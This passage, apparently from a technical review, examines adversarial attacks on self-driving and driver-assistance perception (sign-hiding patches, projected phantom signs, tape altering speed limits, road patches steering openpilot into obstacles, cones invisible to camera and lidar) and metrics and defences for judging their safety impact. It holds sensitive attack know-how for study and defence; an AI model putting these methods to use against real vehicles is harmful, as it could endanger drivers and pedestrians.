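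Wang and colleagues also found that some design changes that had raised an attack's old success rate by more than 20 percentage points raised the new metric, success over the whole approach, by only about 1 point. By the formula, for example, an improvement from 20% to 40% in each of five segments raises the chance of hiding the sign throughout from 0.03% to 1%. Further gains have much effect only when the success rate in every segment is already high.

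They also compared a hiding attack and an appearing attack from the same earlier work. The old metric can rank the hiding attack as easier even though it is much harder at the system level.

### Independence between segments

The product formula treats the segments as independent, which is doubtful for the same reason as the random deletion of detections in the 2023 simulation.

In the extreme case, a patch works in all five segments on half of the approaches and in none on the other half. Hiding and appearing then both succeed 50% of the time, instead of 3% and 97%. Real attacks probably lie in between, so the formulas tend to underestimate how often hiding succeeds and overestimate how often appearing does. Even without independence, hiding succeeds no more often than appearing if both attacks have the same success rates in each segment, because an attack that succeeds in every segment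 has also succeeded in at least one. However, two different patches seldom have the same rates.

Researchers measure *f* as the share of frames in which an attack succeeds, but the formula uses it as the probability that the attack succeeds for a whole segment. For example, a patch might have an independent 50% chance of hiding a sign in each of the 20 frames of a one-second segment. If the car memorizes a sign after a single detection, the patch has about one chance in a million of keeping the sign hidden for that second. If the car needs 20 detections in a row, the patch almost never fails. The formula gives 50% in both cases, and only the manufacturers know which rule their cars follow. The formula is therefore better suited to ranking attacks than to predicting how often a particular car will miss a sign.

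### What memory does not explain

If memory were the main reason the patches failed, the car without it should have been the easiest to fool. It was not:

| Car | Memorizes signs | Result of the hiding attacks |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | No | None succeeded |
| C2 | Yes | Two of six succeeded against the stop sign |
| C3 | Yes | None succeeded |
| C4 | Yes | None succeeded |

Memory can't explain why C1 resisted every patch, because C1 is the car that does not memorize signs. C2, the only car that the patches fooled, does memorize them, which makes its failure more surprising because it had to miss the sign throughout the approach.

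The scoring rule makes the result for C1 hard to interpret. If a brief appearance on the display counted as a failed attack, the patch had to hide the sign for the whole approach, even if the car kept no memory of detected signs. A recording of how long C1 displayed each altered sign would help distinguish partial success, which the scoring rule would conceal, from a complete failure to transfer. The displayed sign would flicker in the first case and stay steady in the second.

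The low speed also made hiding the sign harder. A 50-metre approach takes about 22 seconds at 5 mph and about 3 seconds at 35 mph. If a car needs one second to memorize a sign, it has 22 chances on the slow approach and 3 on the fast one. A patch that works in 90% of these one-second segments would then hide the sign on 10% of slow approaches and 73% of fast ones, assuming the segments are independent. The 28 failures at 5 mph therefore don't rule out success at ordinary road speeds. The successes against C2 are more impressive for the same reason, but the test doesn't show whether the patches would also work with the motion blur and vibration of faster driving.

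Poor transfer is the most likely explanation for most of the failures, although Wang and colleagues could not establish the causes. They did not know the architecture, training data or image processing of any of the four systems. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) give evidence in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* that at least one of the attacks depends heavily on its surrogate. They pasted the appearing version of SIB, which its designers had optimised on YOLO v3, into 1,000 street and other scenes. YOLO v3 reported a stop sign in 98.6% of them. Seven other detectors did so in 5.4% on average, and none did so in more than 20.4%.

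An average over many patches understates what a patient attacker could do. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at the car-electronics company Harman attacked a production system when they could see only its final reading. They trained their own networks on German speed limit signs and restricted the perturbations to shades of grey to make them look like wear or sun damage. They initially expected fewer than 5% of their designs to transfer, but they report signs that consistently fooled the sign recognition of a real car in drive-by tests. These attacks changed the reading of a speed limit instead of hiding the sign, so their success doesn't contradict the newer results. It suggests that someone with access to the target model can try many designs and keep the few that work, which took only six attempts on C2.

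### Phantom signs on two more cars

By these metrics, appearing attacks should work much better against cars that memorize signs. In a UC Irvine press release (2025), Wang said that memorization makes spoofing a stop sign "much easier than we expected". The four-car test covered only hiding attacks, so it did not check this on the road.

Later in 2025, Ma and colleagues used a text-to-image model to produce images that detectors take for traffic signs but people take for logos or street art. Their study shares two authors with the four-car test, so it is a follow-up rather than an independent replication. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought such an image contained a real sign, compared with 90% for an actual sign. The disguise is far from perfect, because only 41% thought the images were likely to appear in daily life.

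The researchers drove two production cars past the printed images on a sunny afternoon. One car does not recognise stop signs, so the main target was a 5 km/h speed limit. They tried a "Children Crossing" sign on the other car. They placed the images directly ahead of the car and off to the side. They drove past ten times in each scenario while someone in the back seat watched the displays, and moved the car away from the site between runs to clear its memory. The attack succeeded in 97% of runs.

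Memory can't explain all of the large difference between this result and 6.67%, because the new images also transfer much better than the older patches. In the digital test on all eight detectors, including SIB's own surrogate, SIB averaged 17.0% and the new images averaged 82.7%. Ma and colleagues admit they don't understand why. A cleaner comparison would use hiding and appearing attacks of similar strength on the same cars.

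Ma and colleagues' stop-sign image fooled a research detector in only 47.8% of frames at night. They argue that memorization could raise this to 100% at the level of the car's system, but they did not test this claim in traffic, and they tested production cars only by day. By the formula, a success rate of 47.8% per segment would rise above 96% after five independent segments. But if the image fails at night mainly because the camera captures it poorly, the failures in successive segments are not independent.

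*Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* (2021) describes how a phantom sign projected from a drone made a commercial Mobileye driver-assistance camera issue a false notification.

### From the display to the brakes

All these tests on recent cars measured success by the display, which may show signs that the driving software ignores and omit detections that it uses. The memory that keeps a stop sign on the dashboard for a minute may not be the one used for braking, if the car brakes for stop signs at all. Where sign recognition only informs the driver, hiding a stop sign from the system has no effect on an attentive driver, who can still see it.

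The researchers measured what the dashboard displayed, and the only sign that any patch hid was a stop sign in one car model. The press release from UC Irvine claimed more. It said that such attacks can trigger emergency braking and make cars speed or ignore road commands, and it described stickers on "stop or speed limit signs" as confusing self-driving vehicles.

A simulation by Ma and colleagues shows why the appearing metric can't replace measuring how a car behaves. They ran each attack ten times in a simulated self-driving car and counted how often the car stopped for the phantom sign. It stopped every time for their own image and never for SIB or for two versions of an older image-generation attack. They attribute the difference to detection range. In a separate physical test, YOLO v3 detected their image from as far as 30 metres, but SIB only from about 15 metres. A single detection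 of SIB would count as a success under the metric, but in the simulation the detections came too late to affect the car. One of the older images, which still contained the word "STOP", never stopped the car even though it fooled the eight research detectors in 45.8% of digital tests on average. A metric for behaviour would therefore have to take distance into account, as the system-critical range does for hidden signs.

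A misread sign has changed the speed of a real car at least once. *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), from the security company McAfee, describes tests on a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X, both with a Mobileye camera. The researchers began with four stickers designed using their own classifier and removed them one by one. Eventually, a five-centimetre strip of black tape that lengthened the middle bar of the "3" was enough for the car to read a 35 mph limit as 85. The cars' cruise control could adopt the speed limit the camera had read. When the driver double-tapped the lever to engage it, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the testers braked well before it reached that speed.

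The misreading alone changed only the display, and the car sped up only because the driver activated a function that relied on the display. An attentive driver would notice a car accelerating to 85 mph in a 35 mph zone, but someone looking away might not notice until the car was going much too fast for the road. A false limit of 5 km/h on a motorway could also be dangerous. Ma and colleagues warn that sudden slowing might cause a rear-end collision, but they did not test whether either of their production cars would slow down.

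McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye about the problem 90 days before publication. Both expressed interest but mentioned no plans to fix the existing cars, and Mobileye said that newer versions of its camera handled such cases. In what McAfee calls very limited testing, a 2020 car with the latest camera did not misread the sign. Fortune (2020) quotes a company response that autonomous vehicles will supplement sensing with other sources, such as crowd-sourced maps. A map could show that an 85 mph reading on a 35 mph road is wrong. It is less useful against a false temporary limit, because temporary signs are supposed to override the map.

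After the four-car test, Wang and colleagues informed the companies and kept the affected models anonymous. This protects drivers but prevents outsiders from repeating the test on C2 or finding out whether an update has fixed the problem. No independent group appears to have repeated the test on a comparable range of cars.

Newer papers still often test their attacks on research models. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) uses classifiers for two standard collections of German and American sign images. Its scenarios have names such as "Brake" and "Ignore stop", but success means only that a classifier changed its label. The hardest change tested was from a stop sign to a speed limit, probably because the two signs look so different.

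## Missed and invented obstacles

A car that fails to detect an obstacle may hit it, and a car that detects a nonexistent one may brake or swerve unnecessarily. An attack that severely reduces a detector's average precision does not necessarily make the car drive badly.

Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, were among the first to test this. (This is not the survey of sensor attacks described earlier, which is also by a Zhang and colleagues.) They attacked Stereo R-CNN and DSGN, two detectors that use a pair of cameras to place three-dimensional boxes around objects, and passed the boxes to a motion planner. For each setting they used 600 scenes from KITTI, a collection of recorded driving. The planner had to find a path to a spot 15 metres ahead, in the same lane or the next lane to the left or right.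 The car started at 22–29 km/h on streets and 40–47 km/h on faster roads. The researchers counted how often the planner found a path, and how many of those paths led to a collision.

One attack perturbed the full image, changing each pixel value by at most 0.4 in its mildest form and 4 in its strongest, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The mildest form cut DSGN's average precision from 53% to 14% on the middle of KITTI's three difficulty levels, and stronger forms brought it close to zero. The other attack was a patch with a radius of at most 38 pixels, trained for each detector and pasted into the images digitally. It lowered the detectors' precision by at most 9 percentage points.

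The table shows the strongest version of each attack. The patch was in the part of the image the car was heading towards, and its precision figures come from the scenes where the car kept its lane.

| Detector | Attack | Precision | Path found, keeping lane | Collisions, keeping lane | Collisions, moving right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSGN | None | 53% | 96.5% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| DSGN | Full image | near 0% | 96.9% | 1.3% | 5.9% |
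| DSGN | Patch | 51% | 96.7% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Stereo R-CNN | None | 38% | 96.4% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Stereo R-CNN | Full image | far lower | 90.6% | 3.5% | 11.3% |
| Stereo R-CNN | Patch | 35% | 57.5% | 4.7% | 4.2% |

The full-image perturbation left DSGN with very low precision, yet the planner found a path as often as before. The patch lowered Stereo R-CNN's precision by only 3 points, but the planner then failed to find a path in over 40% of scenes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a perturbation's effect on precision is decoupled from its effect on safety.

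The full-image perturbation more than tripled the collision rate with both detectors when the car moved to the right-hand lane. With DSGN, there were roughly 30 collisions instead of 9, which is unlikely to be chance. This increase looks small only in comparison with the sharp drop in precision.

Zhang and colleagues combine the two counts into a "safe driving rate", the share of scenes in which the planner produces a path without a collision. With Stereo R-CNN and the car keeping its lane, the patch lowered this rate from 95.3% to 54.7%. Scenes in which the planner found no path account for 39 of the about 41 points lost, and additional collisions account for fewer than 2. A real car that finds no path would presumably stop, so the patch would mostly have halted the car, which is a different hazard from a collision.

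### Ghosts beside the road

Zhang and colleagues attribute the mismatch to where the false detections appeared. The full-image perturbation produced many, but almost all were at the side of the road, where the planner would never have sent the car. The patch produced very few, but some were in the car's path.

Their results with randomly placed patches support this. With Stereo R-CNN, the planner found a path in 76% of scenes when the patch lay in the direction the car was heading and in 92% when it lay elsewhere, about the same as without an attack (90%).

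They suspected that ghost objects appear more often at the roadside because its texture is more varied than plain asphalt, so a slight change to the pixels can more easily make it resemble an object. To test this, they covered the roadside in some attacked images with road texture, and the ghost objects disappeared.

The scoring rule probably also explains part of the mismatch. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true one by at least 70%, measured as shared volume divided by combined volume. For a car 1.6 metres wide, a box of the right size fails if it is 30 cm too far to one side. The car then counts as missed and the box as a false detection, even though a planner that keeps a reasonable distance would hardly behave differently. Zhang and colleagues observed slight drifts in the boxes around real objects, but they consider the ghosts more important.

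The planner worked out each path from a single moment, so the test was not a closed loop, and there was no tracker to discard or prolong brief false detections. At these speeds, a car covers 15 metres in only one to two and a half seconds. The scenes also posed difficulties unrelated to detection, since even with the true positions of all objects, the planner found a safe path into the right-hand lane only 85% of the time. Both detectors date from 2019 or 2020 and used only cameras. The study is good evidence that precision can mislead, but it doesn't establish how often an attacked car would crash.

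### Ghosts in the lane

Real cars have braked for obstacles that were not there. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (advanced driver-assistance systems), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) projected an image of a pedestrian onto the road in front of a Tesla Model X, and its Autopilot applied the brakes. They also showed a stop sign for 125 milliseconds within an advertisement on a digital billboard, and Autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road.

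These phantoms are ordinary pictures of a person or a sign, and the camera's software recognised them as such. They are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because nobody optimised them against a network. An attacker needs only a projector or access to an internet-connected billboard. The projections need darkness to be visible, and Machine Learning Times' *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot* reports that they worked at night.

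Whether such braking causes a crash depends largely on how long it lasts. Suppose two cars are travelling at 90 km/h, 25 metres apart, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the front car brakes at 7 metres per second squared for half a second and then holds its speed, the gap shrinks by less than 5 metres before the other driver reacts. If the front car brakes to a stop instead, and the driver behind brakes just as hard after reacting, the rear car hits it while travelling about 38 km/h faster. A ghost that appears for only a few frames might cause just the brief braking, unless the car commits to stopping, as the Tesla did for the billboard.

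Nassi and colleagues fooled a Tesla and a Mobileye 630. Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images* points out that both systems were Level 2, so a human driver was supposed to be watching. That driver can override unnecessary braking but may not understand its cause if the phantom lasted an eighth of a second, and the driver of a car behind has no control over the braking.

### When a second sensor helps

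A projected pedestrian has no depth, so radar and ultrasonic sensors should detect only the road. Nassi and colleagues think the Tesla braked anyway because of a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car reacts to the camera's detection even if no other sensor confirms it. This is a guess, since Tesla's software is not public. The policy would be reasonable, because radar can miss a real pedestrian, and ignoring a real pedestrian is worse than braking for a projected one.

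How much a second sensor helps depends on the rule for combining the two. Suppose that each sensor misses 1% of real obstacles and reports a phantom in 1% of empty scenes, and that the two make their errors independently:

| Rule | Real obstacle missed | Phantom accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor only | 1% | 1% |
| Brake if either sensor reports an obstacle | 0.01% | 2% |
| Brake only if both report it | 2% | 0.01% |

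If the car accepts an object that either sensor detects, a hiding attack has to fool both sensors but an appearing attack only one. Requiring both sensors to agree reverses this. A designer can also add a check on the camera's detections. Nassi and colleagues trained four small networks to judge whether a detected object is real, using its light, context, surface and depth, and reported a true positive rate of 99.4% with no false positives. Such a filter will cause more harm than the phantom objects unless it very rarely rejects a real person.

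In *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems*, a thesis that also contains the 2021 study, Zhang (2022) instead computes depth once with the lidar and once from the cameras, and treats a large discrepancy as a sign of attack. With one lidar and *n* cameras, this method can identify up to *n* − 2 attacked sensors, so three cameras and a lidar are enough to identify one.

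All of these arrangements rely on at least one sensor being correct. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, tried to fool both sensors with a single object. They changed the object's shape, which affects both sensors, whereas a sticker mainly affects the camera. They moved points on the surface of a digital traffic cone until the camera network and the lidar network both failed to detect it. The result looks like a worn or slightly damaged cone. The attack assumes full knowledge of the networks, which came from open-source driving software such as Apollo.

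They then ran Apollo in a simulator on a single-lane road at 30 km/h. The car stopped for an ordinary cone in all 100 runs and drove into the reshaped cone in all 100. According to the logs, both networks missed the reshaped cone in every frame, so fusion had no detections to combine. The result is unambiguous for this situation, but the 100 runs differ only in small simulation effects and message delays, so they don't show what happens on other roads or at other speeds.

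The physical evidence is more limited. A vehicle with a lidar drove around a 3D-printed cube 75 cm wide, and the lidar network detected the cube in 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for a plain box of the same size. The team then lost access to the vehicle. They tested camera and lidar together on a miniature road with a 1:6.67 scale cone, which neither network detected at 18 of 20 positions. The 20 positions correspond to distances of 3 to 3.5 metres at full size. A car travelling at 30 km/h needs almost 6 metres to stop even when braking hard, so the whole test was within the braking distance, as were the first measurements of stop-sign stickers. In purely digital tests at 5 to 35 metres, the cone went undetected over 95% of the time. The team did not drive a complete self-driving car towards a full-size cone because of cost and safety.

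The attacked software uses fixed rules to combine the sensor data after each network has made its detections. The study leaves fusion by a neural network, which can combine the data earlier, for later work. An object designed for one rule-based system still worked on another about 75% of the time. Smoothing the sensor data lowered the attack's success rate to 66% without harming the detection of normal cones, though an attacker who knew about the smoothing could probably design around it.

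Comparing depth measurements would probably not expose the cone, because the lidar and the cameras both measure its true shape. The error comes from the networks that interpret the measurements. Adding a different kind of sensor, or one mounted elsewhere on the car, would give the attacker another view to defeat. Cao and colleagues suggest both options, but they caution that radar also responds to shape and that the best detectors for radar data are also neural networks. Adding a sensor therefore helps most against an attack that acts on one sensor's physics, such as projected light.

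### Weighting errors by their effect on driving

If the location of an error matters so much, the score should depend on it. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) proposed weighting each error by its effect on a planner's output. They trained a network on about 1.2 million recorded trajectories to predict where a car will be over the next four seconds, given a map and the objects around it. The network outputs a probability for each 30 cm square on a grid. They run the network once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measure how far the two predictions differ.

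Let *o*\* be the true objects, *ô* the detected ones, and *x*<sub>t+Δ</sub> the car's position after a further time Δ. The planning KL-divergence, or PKL, is

$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{0<\Delta\le T} D_{KL}\Big(p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o^*)\;\Big\|\;p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid \hat{o})\Big), \qquad D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i},$$

where *T* is four seconds and *i* runs over the squares of the grid. The Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*<sub>KL</sub> is zero when two distributions are identical. It is large when *Q* gives little probability to something that *P* considers likely. A perfect detector therefore has a PKL of 0, and higher values are worse.

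A made-up scene with ten objects shows the effect. One is a pedestrian in the lane ahead, and five are cars parked in a side street. To keep the arithmetic short, the example has only one time step and puts the squares into three groups, according to whether the car has carried on, stopped short or moved over.

| Input to the planner | Carried on | Stopped short | Moved over | Objects found | Divergence |
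|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True objects | 5% | 90% | 5% | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Detector A, misses the pedestrian | 90% | 5% | 5% | 9 of 10 | 2.46 |
| Detector B, misses the parked cars | 6% | 88% | 6% | 5 of 10 | 0.002 |

For detector A, the sum is 0.05 ln(0.05/0.90) + 0.90 ln(0.90/0.05) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.05) = −0.14 + 2.60 + 0 = 2.46. The single missed pedestrian counts over a thousand times as much as the five parked cars together. Ranking the detectors by object count would have reversed their order.

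On real data, PKL penalised missing a near or fast vehicle more than missing a distant or slow one, although nobody had programmed it to. The most damaging false detections were on the car's likely path. Philion and colleagues also asked crowd workers which of two sets of errors was more dangerous. They chose cases in which PKL disagreed with the nuScenes Detection Score, a standard measure that combines precision with errors in position, size and other properties. The workers agreed with PKL in 79% of 730 responses, but some of their comments suggest they misunderstood the task, so the figure is only a rough indication.

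### Faults inherited from the planner

PKL measures how much a detector's errors affect its planner, which may differ from how much they affect safety. If the planner has never learned to slow down for a child on the pavement, a detector can miss the child without getting a worse score. A planner that ignored its input would give every detector a perfect score. Philion and colleagues used a planner trained to imitate recorded driving, and they don't claim it was perfect. The position it predicted as most likely was on average 1.27 metres from where the car actually went.

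*Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) avoids measures based on KL divergence because they assume real randomness in the controller or the data, which is not always present. If a planner always outputs a single path, the divergence is either zero or infinite.

Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, object that the size of a change in behaviour doesn't measure the harm it does. A planner might take a long but harmless detour around a phantom cone, or clip a real one because of a slight misjudgement that barely changes its path. Their alternative requires a planner that assigns a utility to each action. They measure how much a perception error reduces the best action's advantage over each rival, and take the largest reduction as the score.

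In one example, a cone stands beside the car's path, but the detector places it in the path. Hitting the cone carries a penalty of 10, and braking hard carries a penalty of 5. With the true position, carrying on is better than braking by 5. With the detected position, carrying on appears worse by 5, so the error scores −10. An error that moved the cone to another spot beside the path would score 0.

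Li and Yang's score differs most clearly from PKL when a car fails to detect an obstacle at various distances. They simulated a car at 50 km/h that brakes gently and needs about 30 metres to stop. Under PKL, a miss was worse the closer the obstacle was, whereas their score was worst at 30 metres, which corresponds to the near end of the system-critical range for stop signs, because at shorter distances the car would have hit the obstacle even if it had detected it. This cut-off is too sharp for collisions. By the same figures, a car that starts to respond at 20 metres hits the obstacle at about 32 km/h instead of 50, which could determine whether a pedestrian survives.

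Ten human drivers compared pairs of scenes on which PKL and the utility-based score disagreed, and preferred the utility-based score by 61% to 39%. Li and Yang acknowledge that their score still depends on the planner. They advise testing the planner thoroughly first and never comparing scores from different planners.

Jha, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Watch Out for the Safety-Threatening Actors*, try to reduce this dependence by counting the safe paths that each road user takes away. If *Z* is the set of safe paths with everyone present, *Z*<sub>−i</sub> the set without road user *i*, and *Z*<sub>∅</sub> the set on an empty road, the threat from *i* is

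$$\frac{|Z_{-i}| - |Z|}{|Z_{\varnothing}|}.$$

If an empty road offers 100 safe paths, the actual traffic leaves 40, and removing one van would leave 70, the van scores 0.3. In a collection of real driving data, only 0.257% of road users scored 0.9 or more, so almost all the objects in an overall average hardly constrain the car. The indicator was designed to rank road users. A tester could also use it to weight a detector's misses, but would need to correct for groups. If two pedestrians cross side by side, removing either one leaves the road blocked, so both score close to zero, and a detector that missed them both would barely be penalized.

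None of this proves that weighted scores predict crashes better. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested 16 lidar detectors in closed-loop driving simulations. Ordinary average precision had a correlation of 0.90 with the number of collisions. The average distance between the paths planned from true and detected objects, a simpler measure related to PKL, had a correlation of 0.77. Precision weighted towards nearby objects had the highest, at 0.96. The study used one planner and did not test PKL itself, and with only 16 detectors, the difference between 0.90 and 0.77 is not very reliable.

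This result is consistent with the finding that precision can be a poor measure of safety, because Schreier and colleagues did not attack the detectors they tested. Among ordinary detectors, one that finds more objects overall usually also finds more of those in the car's path, so precision is a fair guide to both. But an attacker can choose which errors to cause, and the patch against Stereo R-CNN blocked the lane while leaving almost every other detection intact.

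## Lane centring and following distance

Lane centring steers by the estimated position and direction of the lane, and adaptive cruise control sets the speed by the estimated distance to the car ahead. Both of these common driver-assistance functions rely on continuous estimates, whereas a detector either finds an obstacle or misses it. A small error in these estimates directly changes the steering or the throttle, and its effects add up if the error keeps the same sign from frame to frame.

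### How a steering error adds up

Suppose a perception error makes a car travelling at 65 mph (29 m/s) point 2° away from the direction of its lane. It moves sideways at

$$v \sin\theta = 29.1 \times \sin 2^\circ \approx 1.0\ \text{m/s}.$$

A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. At this rate the margin is gone in 0.84 seconds, or 17 frames at 20 frames per second. Other error patterns do much less in the same time:

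| Heading error during one second | Sideways shift |
|---|---|
| 2° to the left in every frame | 1.01 m, over the line after 17 frames |
| 2° to the left for three frames, then none | 0.15 m |
| 2° to the left and right alternately | at most 0.05 m |
| 2° to the left or right at random | typically about 0.2 m |

An average of the error's size over all frames would score the constant and the alternating error as equally bad.

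The example leaves out the controller's response to the drift. If the system estimates only the lane's direction wrongly, it still detects that the car has left the centre and steers back. With a 2° error, a controller that aims for a point on the centreline 20 metres ahead would settle about 0.7 metres off centre (20 × sin 2°), which is still inside the lane. The error would have to grow, or affect the estimated position as well, to push the car out of the lane.

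### The dirty road

In 2019, researchers at the Chinese company Tencent used white stickers to make a fake lane line on a stretch of road without lane markings, and a Tesla on Autopilot followed it. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, point out that such roads are outside the operational design domain of lane centring. This limits what the test showed about normal use.

Sato and colleagues attacked lane centring on marked roads. They targeted a December 2019 version of openpilot, an open-source Level 2 system that owners can add to more than 80 car models. Its network locates points along the left and right lane lines, and the software fits curves to these points and steers midway between the curves. The attack is a large asphalt-coloured patch with pale stains that resemble dirt. The real lane lines remain visible on it, so a person sees an ordinary lane, but the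 stains bend the path that the software computes.

Such a patch has to keep working after the car starts to turn and its camera records the road from a different position. Sato and colleagues therefore simulated the car's motion and warped each frame of a recorded drive to match the car's new position. This makes the test a closed loop, although the images come from a recording.

"Dirty Road Can Attack" counts an attack as successful if the car reaches the lane line within 2.5 seconds, which it takes as a driver's average reaction time. A car 2.13 metres wide including mirrors has to shift 0.735 metres to reach the line on a highway and 0.285 metres on a narrower local road.

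The system can turn the steering wheel by at most 0.25° every hundredth of a second, or 1.25° per camera frame. At 45 mph, a single wrong frame therefore shifts the car by no more than 0.3 millimetres before the next one. But if the wheel keeps turning at this rate, each frame adds to a heading that is already wrong. The shift in the *k*-th frame is then *k*² times the shift in the first, and the total after *n* frames is

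$$0.3\ \text{mm} \times (1^2 + 2^2 + \dots + n^2).$$

Three perturbed frames move the car 4 millimetres sideways, and ten move it 12 centimetres. After 19 frames, or just under a second, the car has moved 74 centimetres, enough to reach the lane line on a highway.

The measured times are close to this. Sato and colleagues took 40 ten-second clips of Californian driving, half of them on highways. For each clip, they designed one patch to push the car left and one to push it right, which gave 80 scenarios. The faintest patches succeeded in 97.5% of the scenarios, and two versions that were easier to see succeeded in all of them. The average time to success was 0.89 to 0.90 seconds across the three versions.

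Success depended on a long patch and on accounting for the car's motion:

| Attack | 12 m long | 36 m long |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty patch, designed with the car's motion | 66% | 100% |
| Dirty patch, designed for single frames | 0% | 50% |
| Painted white line | 2.5% | 54% |

The Tencent stickers covered less than 5 metres. On a road with real lane lines, something that short would probably have had little effect on openpilot.

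### From the patch to a collision

Sato and colleagues (2021) could not lay a patch on a public road, so they tested the attack in parts. They printed a road and a patch at 1:12 scale and pointed openpilot's camera at them. The system's steering command was 24.5° to the left, close to the predicted 23.4°. Without the patch, it was 0.9° to the right. The effect persisted under 12 lighting conditions, but the brightest was equivalent to an overcast midday, and direct sunlight is up to a hundred times brighter.

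In a driving simulator, a 70-metre patch made the car steer into a concrete barrier or an oncoming lorry in all ten runs from each of 18 starting positions. The researchers then drove a 2019 Toyota Camry with openpilot at 28 mph past cardboard boxes just outside its lane. They fed the false lane positions recorded in the simulation directly into the software instead of using a patch. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the false data and in none of the ten without it.

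The Camry's automatic emergency braking never activated. Sato and colleagues attribute this to a cautious setting that avoids false alarms. The cardboard boxes may also have contributed, since they reflect radar poorly and do not look like a car. The result is therefore weak evidence about how the brakes would respond to a real vehicle. It is better evidence about the lane departure warning, which did not activate because it relied on the same corrupted lane positions as the steering.

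No test combined a full-size patch, a camera and a moving car. Each part of the attack worked when tested separately, but motion blur, sunlight and vibration might weaken it when they occur together. All the results come from one company's software. Patches designed for one version of openpilot's network worked on two other versions 63% of the time on average, and Sato and colleagues could not test whether they would work on a Tesla or a Cadillac.

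They also tested five defences that alter the camera image, including blurring, compression and added noise. At settings that did not impair normal driving, the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

### The distance to the car ahead

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) later used the same software family to test attacks on following distance. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, they attacked the openpilot network that estimates the distance to the car ahead from the camera image. They altered the part of each recorded frame that shows that car and measured how much the estimate changed. FGSM perturbs the image in a single step in the direction that most increases the error, Auto-PGD takes many smaller steps, and CAP-Attack updates a patch from one frame to the next. The table gives average errors in metres. A positive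 error means the car ahead appears farther away than it is.

| Perturbation | 0–20 m | 20–40 m | 40–60 m | 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FGSM | 18.3 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| CAP-Attack | 29.6 | 6.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Auto-PGD | 34.5 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 8.5 |

The error is largest at close range, probably because the car ahead fills more of the image, so the perturbation covers more pixels. Close range is also where a car has the least room to brake. With the Auto-PGD error, a car 15 metres ahead would appear to be about 50 metres away, and adaptive cruise control might speed up to close the gap.

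The danger of this error depends on what the car ahead does. Suppose both cars are travelling at 10 m/s (22 mph), 15 metres apart, and the rear car starts to accelerate at 1.5 metres per second squared. If the front car holds its speed, the rear car takes 4.5 seconds to close the gap. A driver who brakes after 2.5 seconds still has about 10 metres, which is plenty. If the front car instead brakes to a stop at 6 metres per second squared just as the error begins, they collide after 2 seconds.

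These are calculations because Chen and colleagues measured errors on recorded video, without connecting the network to a car or simulator. Many cars also measure the distance with radar, which changes to the camera image don't affect.

### What the defences recovered and cost

Chen and colleagues then tried several defences. Some process the image before the network sees it, by blurring it, reducing the number of colour levels, or randomly resizing it or adding noise. Adversarial training retrains the network on attacked images, in this case a mixture from all four perturbations. A diffusion model, a type of image generator, can also redraw the frame without the perturbation. The results against Auto-PGD were:

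| Defence | Error at 0–20 m | Error at 60–80 m | Extra time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 m | 8.5 m | none |
| Median blur | 25.6 m | 2.2 m | about 20 ms |
| Fewer colour levels | 28.9 m | 0.9 m | about 20 ms |
| Randomisation | 5.0 m | −21.3 m | about 20 ms |
| Adversarial training, mixed attacks | 5.8 m | 1.5 m | none |
| Diffusion model | 5.0 m | −3.8 m | 1–2 s |

Randomisation removed most of the error at close range but made distant cars appear over 20 metres too close under every perturbation, including plain noise. A car with this defence might therefore often slow down for traffic that is far away. The diffusion model is accurate but far too slow, because a car at 65 mph travels 29 to 58 metres in the time the model takes to clean one frame.

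Chen and colleagues consider adversarial training the most practical choice because it adds no processing time. They warn that it harms accuracy at long range, because the retrained network placed cars at 60–80 metres an average of 43 metres too close under random noise. But the same network was off by less than 1.5 metres at that range against the three deliberate attacks, so the problem may be specific to noise or an artefact of the measurement. The study does not list the retrained network's errors on unaltered images, which would help to decide between these explanations.

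The averages are of signed errors, so an error of +10 metres in one frame and −10 in the next would cancel out. The small averages for random noise may therefore hide larger errors in individual frames. The car's inertia would smooth out some of the effect of these errors, but a single large underestimate of the distance might still trigger the brakes.

### Noise, fog and snow

Random noise hardly changed the distance estimate, but it impaired stop-sign detection. In the same study, a detector found 63% of stop signs under noise, compared with 89% under Auto-PGD, the strongest attack on distance. Each function therefore needs its own tests with natural perturbations.

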